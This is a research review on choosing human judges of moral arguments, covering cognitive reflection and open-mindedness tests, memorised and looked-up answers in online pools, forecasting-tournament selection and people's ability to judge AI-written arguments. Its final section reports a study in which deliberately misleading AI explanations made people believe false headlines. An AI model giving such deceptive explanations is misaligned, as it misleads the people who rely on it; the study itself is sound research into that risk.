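Most dilemma studies measure only whether people find the sacrifice acceptable. A utilitarian should also consider it the better choice, or even a duty. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (Royzman, Landy and Leeman, 2015) asked both whether the sacrifice was permissible and whether it was required, and found that CRT scores predicted the view that it is permissible but optional. According to Gouiran and Cova, the correlations with this view were .17 and .29 in the two studies, compared with −.03 and −.13 for the view that the sacrifice is required. CRT scores did not predict whether people would make the sacrifice themselves (.04).

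The difference is smaller in Gouiran and Cova's own data. CRT scores correlated at .16 with calling the act permissible, at .12 with calling it the best option and at .08 with calling it a duty. These correlations are too close to establish a difference, especially since fewer than half of the participants answered the question about permissibility.

If high scorers are mainly more permissive, they should also condemn harmless taboo acts less, and they do. Royzman and colleagues reported this in 2014, and Gouiran and Cova found in their first sample that tolerance of such acts correlated with scores on the CRT (.22) and on belief-bias syllogisms (.29). The tolerance seems to be selective. In an experiment with 572 Americans, people with higher CRT scores were less likely to say that passionate kissing between a brother and sister would still be wrong in a country that had agreed to allow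 it (−.17), but no less likely to say so about selling fake concert tickets (.00). One interpretation is that reflective people distinguish better between acts that hurt someone and acts that merely break a convention.

Cases where helping others requires a personal sacrifice are the best test of whether high scorers are really utilitarian. Gouiran and Cova described people who bought a house instead of giving the money to charity, or who chose not to enter a burning building to save those inside. Strict utilitarians would condemn these choices, because the alternative would do more good. People with higher scores condemned them less (−.14 for the CRT and −.16 for the syllogisms). High scorers were therefore further from the utilitarian answer when it was demanding, although they were closer to it when it was permissive.

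Gouiran and Cova call this tendency moral leniency, which is different from leniency towards arguments. They measured it with ten minor wrongs, such as leaving a dog's mess in a park, and found small correlations with most of the reflection measures. But leniency accounted for only about 15% of the relationship between reflective style and judgments of harmless taboo acts, and about 16% of the relationship between reflective style and judgments of costly help, so most of each relationship must have some other source. High scorers may, for example, see more considerations on each side and so hesitate to condemn.

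Need for cognition was unrelated to any of these judgments in the same sample. Choosing people for this trait therefore seems the least likely to favor particular moral views, although the trait is also a poor predictor of who rejects bad arguments. If an AI system tells a user that she has a duty to give away most of her savings, a panel chosen for high scores on the other traits may find the reasoning weak partly because they find the conclusion too strict.

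### Open-minded thinking, religion and politics

AOT correlates more strongly with moral and political views than the CRT does, but how strongly depends a lot on the questionnaire. Stanovich and Toplak consistently found correlations between −.25 and −.40 with religiosity. Other researchers, using short AOT scales, reported much stronger correlations, including −.70 with the belief that morality rests on divine authority. If that figure were typical, choosing judges by a minimum AOT score would come close to choosing them by their religious beliefs.

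Stanovich and Toplak blame items about revising one's beliefs for the very high correlations found with three short scales. Such items made up 50% to 71% of those scales, compared with about 24% to 30% of Stanovich and Toplak's own. Religious respondents may read "belief" as their faith, while secular ones may think of something much easier to give up, such as preferring Pepsi to Coke. Stanovich and Toplak admit that the researchers who wrote the items were all secular and did not notice the problem for years.

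Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, tested this explanation with 539 Americans. Half received an eight-item scale that asked about "beliefs", and half received a version that asked about "opinions". The table gives the correlations with each version.

| | "Beliefs" | "Opinions" |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |
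| Traditional moral values | −.37 | −.17 |
| Conservative opinions | −.55 | −.36 |
| Care and fairness values | .12 | .48 |

The new wording halved the correlation with religious belief, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .01). But the reworded scale was related to moral and political views too. People high in AOT were still more liberal, and the correlation with support for same-sex marriage hardly changed (.37 and .33), although the one with support for legal abortion fell from .37 to .18. The correlation with care and fairness values rose. Pennycook and colleagues also reworded two items in other ways, so the word "belief" may not explain every difference.

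They then gave the "opinions" version to 778 other Americans and analysed each political group separately.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative opinions | −.50 | −.20 | .05 |
| Traditional moral values | −.26 | −.14 | .04 |
| Religious belief | −.27 | −.16 | −.07 |
| Support for the death penalty | −.28 | −.03 | .21 |
| Care and fairness values | .47 | .34 | .35 |
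| Acceptance of science | .46 | .32 | .19 |

AOT predicted most views much better among Democrats than among Republicans. The scale of conservative opinions was less reliable for Republicans (.52 compared with .69), but this can't explain the difference, because the correlations after correction for unreliability would be about −.71 for Democrats and .08 for Republicans. The CRT showed a similar but weaker pattern (−.39 and .07).

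The moral views that an AOT test selects therefore depend on who applies. High scorers among Democratic applicants would probably be clearly more liberal than other Democrats, while high scorers among Republicans would have roughly the same views as other Republicans on most issues. Democrats also scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, so a cut-off would admit a somewhat larger share of Democrats than of Republicans.

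### Whether high scorers have better moral views

An organisation might not mind selecting for these views if they were better than the alternatives, and there is a serious argument that they are. People high in AOT are more likely to accept established science and less likely to believe in conspiracies or the paranormal. In these areas, evidence can show who is right, and open-minded people usually are. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally helps people form sound beliefs. If careful thinking corrects factual mistakes, it could also correct moral mistakes, especially those that rest on factual ones.

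Alternatively, the traits may be common in a group whose views differ for other reasons. A child in a devout family may learn that loyalty to one's convictions is a virtue and that traditional morality is correct. She will later score low on AOT and hold traditional views, even if neither influenced the other. Similarly, endorsing open-mindedness may be part of being a liberal Democrat, in which case the questionnaire partly measures political identity. The weak correlations among Republicans fit this account rather well, because a habit that corrects moral errors should presumably correct theirs too. These correlations are not conclusive, since people in the two parties may rely on different sources of information.

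Better surveys of the same kind couldn't show whether the traits or the moral views came first, or whether something else produced both, because they measure traits and views at one time. An experiment could in principle train people in open-minded thinking and see whether their moral views changed. But it would not show that the new views were better, because people disagree about the standard for judging moral views. A utilitarian can take the correlation between AOT and concern for outcomes as a sign that the test finds good moral thinkers, while a deontologist can take it as a sign that the test is biased. Asking high scorers which of them is right would be circular, because it assumes that high scorers are better judges of moral questions.

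Agreement among thoughtful people who started from opposing views would be better evidence. In the surveys, people high in AOT rated care and fairness as more important in all three political groups, which hints at such agreement. But hardly anyone rejects these values, and rating them as important commits a person to very little on any disputed question. On the death penalty, high scorers in the two parties lean in opposite directions, so open-mindedness can't be leading both groups towards the better view.

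## Studies of the Cognitive Reflection Test in online pools

A CRT score can help in choosing judges only if it reflects the applicant's own thinking. Organisations often recruit evaluators from online pools, whose members complete surveys and other small tasks for pay. Many of these people have seen the test before, and some remember that the ball in the bat-and-ball question costs 5 cents instead of working it out.

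### How many people have seen the test

In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, Haigh (2016) gave the original test to 142 volunteers from social media and participant pools, then asked whether they had seen any of the problems before. Just over half (51.4%) had. They averaged 2.36 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.48 for the other volunteers, and 62% of them got all three right, compared with 29% of the others. About a third of this group had seen the problems in earlier studies, and most of the rest named popular media, school or university.

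The test is also well known outside online pools. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips (2016) collected paper questionnaires from 2,272 German speakers, whom research assistants found through friends and relatives. Of those with complete answers, 44.9% had done these or similar problems before. They averaged 1.65 on the test, compared with 1.21 for the rest. This gap may be smaller than Haigh's partly because the question was broader, since "similar" could include other trick puzzles.

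Neither study shows that exposure caused the higher scores. The experienced people in Stieger and Reips' sample were better educated and about eight years younger on average. Experience still helped predict scores after the researchers controlled for education and age, but people who like puzzles and are good at them may also be more likely to come across them.

### What repeated testing does to scores

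A better method is to follow the same people over time. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked 14,053 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker took the test between 1 and 25 times. Scores rose by an average of only 0.024 problems per exposure, whereas the gain estimated from people's own reports of whether they had seen the test was 0.829 problems.

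Workers' reports of having seen the problems are misleading because people who can solve the problems are more likely to remember them. Meyer and colleagues had previously given some workers the whole test. Among these workers, those who remembered all three problems averaged 1.97 correct answers, while those who said they had seen none averaged 1.10. All of them had seen the test, so exposure can't explain the gap. Frequent participants also scored higher from the start. Workers who went on to take the test at least seven times in one series averaged 1.76 on the first occasion, compared with 1.41 for those who took it once.

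The 0.024 figure may understate the effect of a first encounter, because many of the workers had probably seen the test before the tracking began. Meyer and colleagues identified 206 people who took it twice and were probably new to it. Their average rose from 1.17 to 1.28, a larger gain but still far smaller than the gap Haigh found.

A rise in the average doesn't by itself make the test worse at predicting anything. If everyone gained half a point, every correlation would stay the same. What matters is whether people keep their rank order, and Meyer and colleagues set out the conditions for this in a simple model:

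Sₙ = S₁ + R + e

Sₙ is a person's score on the nth attempt, S₁ is the first score, R is the improvement due to further reflection, and e is any change unrelated to reflection, such as luck or copying. The later score predicts as well as the first if R and e are both small. It can also predict as well if R is large, as long as e is small and the people who improve are the reflective ones.

Both conditions seem to have held on MTurk. Workers who missed a problem missed it again 90% of the time, and those who solved it solved it again 95% of the time. Almost all improvement occurred among people who kept spending time on the problems, and those who had done well on the other problems improved more often. Of the workers who first got the bat-and-ball problem wrong, 21% solved it on the second attempt if they had solved both other problems, compared with 6% if they had solved neither. Among 1,407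 workers who reported their SAT scores, those scores correlated .38 with CRT scores on the first attempt and .36 with CRT scores on the last.

*Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) reviews other research with similar results. In an analysis of six studies with about 2,500 participants, the test correlated with other measures about as strongly among people who had seen it before as among people who had not. In a reanalysis of eleven more studies, people's first and last scores, typically seven months apart, correlated at .81.

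This is probably because most studies never tell participants whether they were right. Someone who answers 10 cents without any doubt has no reason to answer differently the next time. In an experiment that Woike describes, 62 people worked through 50 variants of the bat-and-ball problem. Thirty-eight were wrong every time, 14 were right every time, and only 10 improved.

Feedback may weaken the test's correlation with some other measures. In one of their series, Meyer and colleagues told workers that the three tempting answers were wrong. When these workers retook the test months later, its correlation with avoiding a well-known error in judging probabilities had fallen from .24 to .19, though its correlation with a nonverbal intelligence test had not fallen. The decline is small, but it is a reason for caution when organisations tell applicants their results.

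### Remembered answers

Scores can be stable even when many participants have memorised the answers. Woike gave each of 1,966 MTurk workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball problem. One version was trivial because it stated that the bat cost $1.00, which left 10 cents for the ball. Nearly everyone solves such problems in other studies, but 13.3% of the workers given this version answered 5 cents, the correct answer to the original problem. These workers had completed far more tasks on the platform than those who answered correctly.

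In another version of the bat-and-ball problem, participants had to give the price of the bat, but 57% of the answers were prices that fitted the ball. About two thirds of these were 10 cents, the familiar wrong answer to the original problem. People therefore remember both their mistakes and their correct answers, which helps explain why repeated testing changes the rank order so little.

The high scores are a bigger problem for a cut-off. On MTurk, 43.5% of workers solved the original bat-and-ball problem, compared with 11.7% of 1,238 people in a commercial panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. The Qualtrics group averaged only 0.45 on the whole test. Requiring two correct answers would be easy to meet on MTurk and very hard to meet in the Qualtrics panel. An organisation could instead compare applicants only with others from the same pool, but that would be unfair if the pools also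 differ in ability, which Woike's comparison can't rule out. Where most people who know the test get a perfect score, as in Haigh's sample, no cut-off can pick out the best of them.

### Reflection or mathematics

Even an honest score from someone new to the test may not measure cognitive reflection. In the 2021 meta-analyses, general intelligence and numerical ability accounted for most of the variation in scores. Comparing CRT problems with ordinary mathematics problems provides more direct evidence. If the CRT is useful because its problems have a tempting wrong answer, problems without one should predict less.

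Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, made this comparison with standard problems from an item bank. How well a problem predicted performance on other tasks depended on how good it was as a mathematics problem, and having a tempting answer made no difference. They found the same with a different population and a new set of problems. They conclude that CRT items are excellent mathematics problems but don't seem to be a special category. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection testing*, report that largely the same traits account for scores on the CRT and on the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has no tempting answers.

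*The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* reports that the CRT predicted errors on a wide range of reasoning tasks better than measures of cognitive ability, thinking dispositions or executive functioning. That is impressive for three short problems, but it doesn't show that the CRT predicts errors because of its tempting wrong answers. Three equally good mathematics problems without such answers might have predicted them as well.

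Response times give little support to the idea that low scorers won't make the effort. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, conclude from such data that unwillingness to spend time plays only a limited role in failure on the test. In Meyer and colleagues' records, people who spent longer on the problems did slightly worse (a correlation of −.14), but this evidence is weakened because a person who remembers the answer can be both quick and right.

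If Attali and Bar-Hillel are right, an organisation loses little by replacing the CRT with ordinary mathematics problems, which exist in large banks and don't look like tricks. It would then have to defend choosing judges of ethical reasoning by their mathematical ability. Doing so is reasonable for arguments that rest on figures, but harder to justify for an argument about whether a promise is still binding.

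*Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found that women scored lower than men on the test as a whole and on each of its problems. Sex is a weak predictor of any individual's score, explaining only about 2% of the variation in Stieger and Reips' sample. But if the difference comes from mathematical skill or confidence, a strict cut-off would exclude women for lacking something that most moral arguments don't require.

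### New numbers and new problems

The simplest way to keep remembered answers from helping is to change the numbers. Woike gave 700 MTurk workers the original test and then a version in which, for example, a golden bat and a golden ball cost $5,000 together. The average score fell from 1.93 to 1.60, and far fewer experienced workers answered every question correctly. Part of the drop came from a harder lily-pad problem, which asked when the plants would cover a quarter of the lake instead of half. Scores on the two versions correlated at .84, so most people kept roughly the same rank.

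The new version correlated slightly more strongly with financial literacy (.38 compared with .34) and with self-rated numeracy (.30 compared with .24). Woike counts both as signs of better measurement. For choosing judges, a stronger link with numeracy has both advantages and drawbacks. Men still outscored women, by 0.37 problems on the new version compared with 0.29 on the original.

Other researchers have written new problems. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, introduced the four-item CRT-2 because so many participants knew the original test and because it overlaps with numeracy. In one of the new problems, a farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died, and participants must say how many are left. The tempting answer is 7, and the correct one is 8. According to Haigh's review, another four-item version also avoids the original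 problems, but a seven-item version and the six-item CRT-Long still include all three. An organisation that chose a longer test to avoid familiar items could easily pick one that contains them.

Verbal problems have their own difficulties. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, used problems from the CRT-2 with participants from Prolific, another online pool. One asked how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. The correct answer is none, because it was Noah's ark. Some participants pointed out that it was Noah but gave no number, and Pereira's scoring rule counted them as wrong, although they had clearly seen the trick. Such problems may also depend on prior knowledge, since someone who has never heard of Noah can't find the error by reflecting.

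Mixing problems from several versions of the test makes it less likely that anyone already knows most of them. In *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning of metaphors during sentence comprehension*, a study of how people understand metaphors, participants answered three verbal and three numerical trick questions, along with four ordinary ones included so that people would not expect a trick every time. The researchers dropped any trick question that a participant had seen before and scored the rest. No participant had seen more than two of the six. Dropping familiar questions works only if people report honestly which ones they have seen, and applicants for paid work may have a reason not to.

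More problems also make a test more reliable, and the original is too short to rank individuals well. In Stieger and Reips' sample, its reliability was .60 among people who were new to it and .66 among the others. With a reliability of .62 and the spread of scores in that sample, one person's score has a standard error of about 0.7 problems, so a score of two can't be distinguished with any confidence from a score of one. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, six problems of similar quality would have a reliability of about .77, and ten would have .84. But length alone doesn't guarantee reliability, which was only .57 for the five-item version in the Finnish fallacy study.

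The correlation of .81 between first and last scores is compatible with these low figures, because it shows only that people tend to give the same answers to the same three problems. The low figures are a better guide to how well three problems represent all the similar problems a researcher could have chosen, which is what matters when an applicant's score has to predict how she will do on something else.

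New puzzles are not necessarily better than familiar ones. In another of Woike's studies, 1,011 workers tried two new problems, one about carrying boxes and one about cutting a baguette. Far more people gave the tempting wrong answer than the correct one, so experience with the CRT had not taught them to watch for tricks in general. But the old bat-and-ball problem was better at distinguishing workers who chose gambles with a higher average payout from those who did not. This comparison is imprecise because so few people solved the new problems, but it shows why an organisation should test new items before relying on them.

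### When admission depends on the score

The evidence that the CRT holds up under repeated use comes almost entirely from studies in which workers had little to gain or lose by their answers. Among those in Woike's last study who had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, only 5% had received feedback and 8% had been offered a bonus for solving it. Of the people who had received feedback, 86% solved the problem, compared with 53% of the others. Of those who had been offered a bonus, 75% solved it, compared with 54%. A paid entry test combines the two conditions that those studies mostly lacked, because it rewards correct answers and a rejection is a kind of feedback.

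An experiment from 2021 tested what people do when correct answers pay. The 299 participants took a four-problem CRT online, either in its usual wording or in a new wording whose answers they could not find on the web. Half received a fixed bonus and half received money for each correct answer. The researchers also recorded whether participants switched to another browser tab during the test. Ludwig, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, in *Order-constrained inference to supplement experimental data analytics in behavioral economics*, give the counts from which these percentages come:

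| Wording and payment | People | At least two correct | Switched tabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording, fixed bonus | 76 | 38% | 20% |
| Usual wording, paid per answer | 83 | 54% | 34% |
| New wording, fixed bonus | 73 | 42% | 18% |
| New wording, paid per answer | 67 | 30% | 21% |

Paying people for correct answers raised scores only when they could look the answers up. If payment had made people think harder, scores on the new wording should have risen too. Ludwig and colleagues compared three explanations and found about six times as much support for cheating alone as for effort alone or for a mixture of the two. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small and people may switch tabs for reasons other than cheating. The payment was also small compared with an offer of regular work.

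Looking up answers does more harm than remembering them because it changes the rank order of applicants. Suppose that 17% of applicants would solve all three problems unaided, as in Frederick's samples, and that 30% look up every answer, whatever their ability. About 42% would then have perfect scores, but only four in ten of that group would have earned a perfect score unaided. If unaided scores correlated at .30 with sensitivity to argument quality, and unaided scores below three were also distributed as in Frederick's samples, the correlation for the scores actually recorded would be about .19.

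Meyer and colleagues defend people who look up answers. They argue that someone who searches for the solution must have doubted her first answer, been curious enough to check it, and had the patience to follow the explanation, and that these traits resemble reflection. This is plausible for an unpaid volunteer who searches after a study, but an applicant who searches because the job depends on it may not have doubted her answer.

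Rewording the questions also protects a test less than it did in 2021. It keeps applicants from finding answers by searching for the exact question, but a chatbot can solve a short puzzle in almost any wording. An applicant can use one on her phone, so a record of tab switches would miss it. The same problem affects any unsupervised test with right answers, including numeracy and reading comprehension, as well as written explanations of how the applicant reached an answer. A high score therefore shows only what the applicant can do with her tools. A low score is more informative, because someone who fails with every tool available probably did not try very hard.

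Someone who used a language model to pass the test may also use one to rate arguments, and the organisation would then be paying for one AI system's ratings of another's moral reasoning. A short supervised test with new problems, even if given only to applicants who pass the online test, would catch some of these people before they start work.

### Faking on questionnaires

Applicants can raise their scores on AOT and need for cognition scales without any tools, because the wanted answers are easy to guess. The harm comes from some applicants exaggerating more than others, which can change their rank order.

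Suppose one applicant in five inflates her AOT score by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. If the two groups are equally open-minded and the organisation admits the top 20% of scorers, about 46% of those admitted will have exaggerated. If it admits only the top 5%, the share rises to about 64%. A stricter cut-off would still produce a more open-minded panel, but a larger share of its members would be people willing to misrepresent themselves. Weighting judgments by AOT scores would have a similar effect, because it would give exaggerators extra weight.

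Rewording the questions would help only if it hid which answers the organisation wants, and that is difficult when the trait is so obviously desirable. The scales are more useful when the answers have no consequences for the people who give them. An organisation could give the scales to evaluators it has already admitted, promise that the answers won't affect anyone's pay or work, and check whether high scorers are better at finding known flaws in arguments.

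## Evidence from choosing judges by test score in other tasks

Forecasting is the best-studied task in which researchers have tested people first and found out later who judged well. A forecast that a president has a 75% chance of losing office within the year can be scored against what happens, so researchers can compare choosing judges by their traits with other ways of choosing them. Ethical judgments can't be scored this way, because no later event shows whether someone was right to judge an argument about euthanasia weak.

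### The traits of accurate forecasters

Between 2011 and 2013, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by a certain date. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 people who took part in both years. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had spent about two hours on tests before they started forecasting.

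The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gives and what happens (1 for the outcome that occurs, 0 for the others). If a question has two possible outcomes and the person gave probability p to the one that occurs, the score is

(1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)²

A forecast of 75% for the right outcome scores 0.125, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2. The average participant scored 0.30, while someone who gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. Participants chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each participant's score with other participants' scores on the same question.

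IARPA later ran a second tournament over two seasons. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied 326 volunteers who answered some of 188 questions in 2018, and 547 paid MTurk workers who answered some of 398 questions in 2019. The table gives the correlations with accuracy in all three samples. Positive numbers mean better forecasts. Matrix puzzles and number series test fluid reasoning, the ability to find patterns in unfamiliar material.

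| Measure | Volunteers, 2011–13 | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | .23 | .15 | – |
| Number series | – | .15 | .30 |
| Cognitive reflection | .15 | .20 | – |
| Numeracy | .09 | .15 | .28 |
| AOT | .10 | .15 | .00 |
| Need for cognition | – | .15 | – |
| Political knowledge | .18 and .20 (two tests) | .11 | .10 |
| Accuracy in the first half of the season | – | .36 | .54 |

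Fluid reasoning ranked first among the traits in two samples, and cognitive reflection ranked first in the third. The order of the remaining traits is uncertain. With 326 people, a correlation of .15 has a margin of error of about .11, so the 2018 figures are too imprecise to rank the traits reliably.

Numeracy probably predicted accuracy poorly in the first tournament because the test was too easy. It had three questions, which 93%, 92% and 86% of people answered correctly, and its reliability was only .11. The later seasons used the harder Berlin Numeracy Test, which predicted accuracy among the paid workers almost as well as the number series test did.

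AOT was a weak predictor even in a task that rewards people for changing their minds. In the first tournament, it had no detectable effect in a regression that included intelligence, political knowledge and working conditions, though it had a small effect in a more elaborate model. The correlation of .00 among paid workers is hard to interpret because the eight-item scale had a reliability of .24 in that sample. This low reliability is also a problem for an organisation that hires from such pools, since a questionnaire that works with volunteers may measure very little among paid workers.

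Together, intelligence, political knowledge and AOT had a correlation of .31 with accuracy in the first tournament. If the combined test scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, about 60% of the people in the top half on the tests would also be in the top half on accuracy. That share would probably be higher among more varied applicants, because these volunteers averaged 2.10 on the original CRT, close to the average at MIT.

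The tests may also predict a newcomer's work better than an experienced person's. Scores on the matrix puzzles correlated at .22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at .10 with accuracy on the last 50. Practice may have let lower scorers catch up, although the later questions could have differed from the earlier ones.

### Training, teamwork and effort

The tournament assigned working conditions at random, so Mellers and colleagues could compare them with the traits. Some people received training in probabilistic reasoning, and some worked in teams of about 15 who shared information and criticised one another's reasons. These two conditions had a combined correlation of .34 with accuracy, about the same as the traits. An organisation might therefore gain as much from training its evaluators as from testing them, though it would need training that works for arguments.

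People's behaviour during the tournament predicted accuracy even better. The number of forecasts per question correlated at .49 with accuracy, and time spent before forecasting at .30. But the first correlation partly reflects the scoring, because questions get easier as the deadline approaches and people who keep revising benefit from later news. When the researchers analysed only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. Someone who judges an argument once has no later news to use, so their willingness to revise may matter much less.

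### Traits against past accuracy

According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the organisers of the first tournament chose their "superforecasters" solely by performance rank at the end of a season, not by any trait. A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions.

Even much shorter records are informative. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed. On average, people had attempted about 15 of those questions. The two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation on the remaining questions.

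*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* makes the most direct comparison. The researchers measured past performance on the first 60 questions in 2018 and the first 150 in 2019. They used a middle set of questions to set each predictor's weight, then predicted people's accuracy on the last 64 questions in 2018 and the last 98 in 2019.

| Predictors | 2018 (202 people) | 2019 (391 people) |
|---|---|---|
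| Traits only | .22 | .21 |
| Past performance, simple average | .28 | .48 |
| Past performance, adjusted for difficulty and timing | .41 | .55 |
| Traits and adjusted past performance | .39 | .54 |

In 2019, about 57% of the people in the top half on traits would be in the top half on later accuracy, compared with 69% of those in the top half on adjusted past performance. The traits added nothing once the researchers had a good record of past performance. In 2018, the simple average of past performance was not reliably better than the traits, so a record needs some care in scoring before it is more useful than a test. An unadjusted record partly rewards people for getting easy questions, and it would also favor an evaluator who happens to receive arguments with obvious flaws.

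Traits were much more useful for weighting a crowd. In 2018, the crowd's average forecast had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.271 when everyone counted equally, 0.239 when the researchers gave more weight to people with promising traits, and 0.238 when they used adjusted past performance instead. Errors in ranking individuals matter less when many people's forecasts are averaged. In 2019, past accuracy had a clearer advantage over traits in improving the crowd's forecasts.

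But even the weights based only on traits depended on known outcomes, because the researchers used the middle set of questions to learn how much weight to give each trait. An organisation without known outcomes would have to guess the weights. It might, for example, give AOT a large weight because open-mindedness sounds important in ethics, and it could not find out if the scale was useless in its pool.

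### A short test made of forecasting tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify accurate forecasters without the long wait for a track record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, presents a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of .87. Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for more traditional measures of intelligence.

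The test includes real forecasting questions, so it is partly a work sample. A member of the original Good Judgment Project, the research group behind the superforecasters, summarises what seems to be an earlier version in the newsletter *Telling the Future*. In that version, the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation and the whole test over 60%. An organisation can score the cognitive tasks immediately but has to wait a month or more for the outcomes of the forecasting questions.

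Even 40% is about four times what intelligence, political knowledge and AOT explained in the first tournament. The new tasks probably explain more because they are closer to forecasting. In them, people extrapolate patterns, update a probability on new evidence, and compare ratios. Some of the improvement may come from differences in the samples or in how the researchers measured accuracy.

The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, according to the newsletter. Two thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile, so a cut-off at that point would have excluded the other third. A test of argument evaluation may well have the same weakness. If so, it would be safer to use it to exclude people who miss obvious flaws than to select a small elite.

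### Entry tests and hidden check items

An organisation that pays people to label data (annotation) can choose them in the same three ways as a forecasting tournament. It can give applicants a trait test, or a qualification task, which is a work sample of items like those they will later label. It can also hide check items with known answers among the ordinary work to build up a record of each person's past accuracy.

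The forecasting results suggest that check items would predict the quality of later labels best and a trait test worst. But labelling arguments could differ from forecasting, because a qualification task can contain dozens of items that are scored immediately, while a new forecaster's predictions can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Applicants also know that a qualification task counts and may take unusual care over it, whereas hidden check items show how carefully they usually work.

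A record of check items has to be fairly long before it can separate individuals. Even if one evaluator judges 80% of check items correctly on average and another only 60%, the worse evaluator would score at least as high as the better one about 22% of the time after ten items, and about 3% of the time after forty. If one argument in ten is a check item, each evaluator has to judge 400 arguments to reach forty. A trait test or a work sample is therefore most useful before there is any record.

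### What carries over to moral arguments

No organisation can keep a record of who was right about moral conclusions, because no later event will settle whether euthanasia is permissible.

Forecasting researchers can score people before outcomes are known by comparing each person with the crowd, whose average is usually quite accurate. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) uses similarity to other forecasters in this way, and the newsletter describes such scores as almost as effective as real outcomes. But researchers can trust the method only because they have compared crowds with outcomes many times. If an ethics panel were scored this way and eight of its ten members accepted euthanasia, the other two would get low scores for their opinion, however well they reasoned.

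An organisation can test whether evaluators notice flaws in reasoning by planting them. It can take an argument that experts consider sound and write a second version with one faulty step, for example by reversing a conditional, changing the meaning of "harm" halfway through, or claiming more than the cited figures support. The organisation then knows the right answer about that step, even if people disagree about the conclusion. If evaluators judge both sound and flawed arguments on each side of several issues, the organisation has a record of their past accuracy and can score sensitivity and leniency separately.

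Such flaws are not necessarily too easy to find, since the students in the Nijmegen experiment hardly ever mentioned the planted ones. A more serious limitation is that the record covers only part of the job. We can't tell from it whether an evaluator is right to reject a premise about the moral status of a fetus, or whether she gives a promise too much weight against a patient's safety.

Some moral arguments also contain forecasts. A slippery slope argument against assisted dying might predict that a country will extend its law within ten years to people without a terminal illness. Because this prediction will turn out to be true or false, a person's forecasting record is directly relevant to how well she can judge it. The Finnish participants had the most trouble with slippery slopes, so forecasting skill could be worth looking for in judges.

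For the rest of moral reasoning, the general ranking probably carries over better than the exact correlations. A test that resembles the job draws on the knowledge, skill and effort the job requires, and this should be as true for judging arguments as for forecasting. The correlations for particular traits are less likely to hold. Forecasters give their answers as probabilities and often work from statistics, which favours numerate people, and the tournaments gave them constant feedback, which people who evaluate moral arguments seldom get.

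Mellers and colleagues found that forecasting skill was also fairly general. People who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, and a single factor captured much of the variation. Evaluators of moral arguments may be less consistent, since myside bias on one issue hardly predicts it on another. If so, an organisation would need check items on each issue that matters to it.

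## Studies of people judging AI-written arguments

Most of the arguments in the studies so far came from human authors, often researchers who had written fairly obvious flaws into them. AI systems write fluent, confident text whether or not the reasoning is sound. No published study appears to test whether any of the four traits predicts who can tell sound AI-written ethical arguments from unsound ones. The closest studies use factual claims, record which text people prefer, or measure how far people change their minds.

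### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested whether people with high CRT scores resist misleading AI explanations. Each of 1,192 Americans rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict on whether each statement was true or false, and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The misleading explanation for calling it true was that the organisation was launching a bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without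 Apology".

Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding misleading explanations raised it by another 0.32. Cognitive reflection gave no detectable protection. The estimates of how it changed the effect on false headlines were small and had opposite signs for verdicts alone (0.09 points per standard deviation, p = .20) and verdicts with explanations (0.13 points, p = .15). The cognitive reflection test had only three questions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

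Participants did seem to respond to logic. Danry and colleagues called an explanation invalid if it could be true while the verdict was wrong. The bus tour explanation looks invalid by this definition, since a tour would not show that anyone had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Invalid explanations did less to make people believe false headlines (p = .02). But each headline had only one misleading explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, perhaps seven false headlines for each kind. Some of the difference may come from the headlines.

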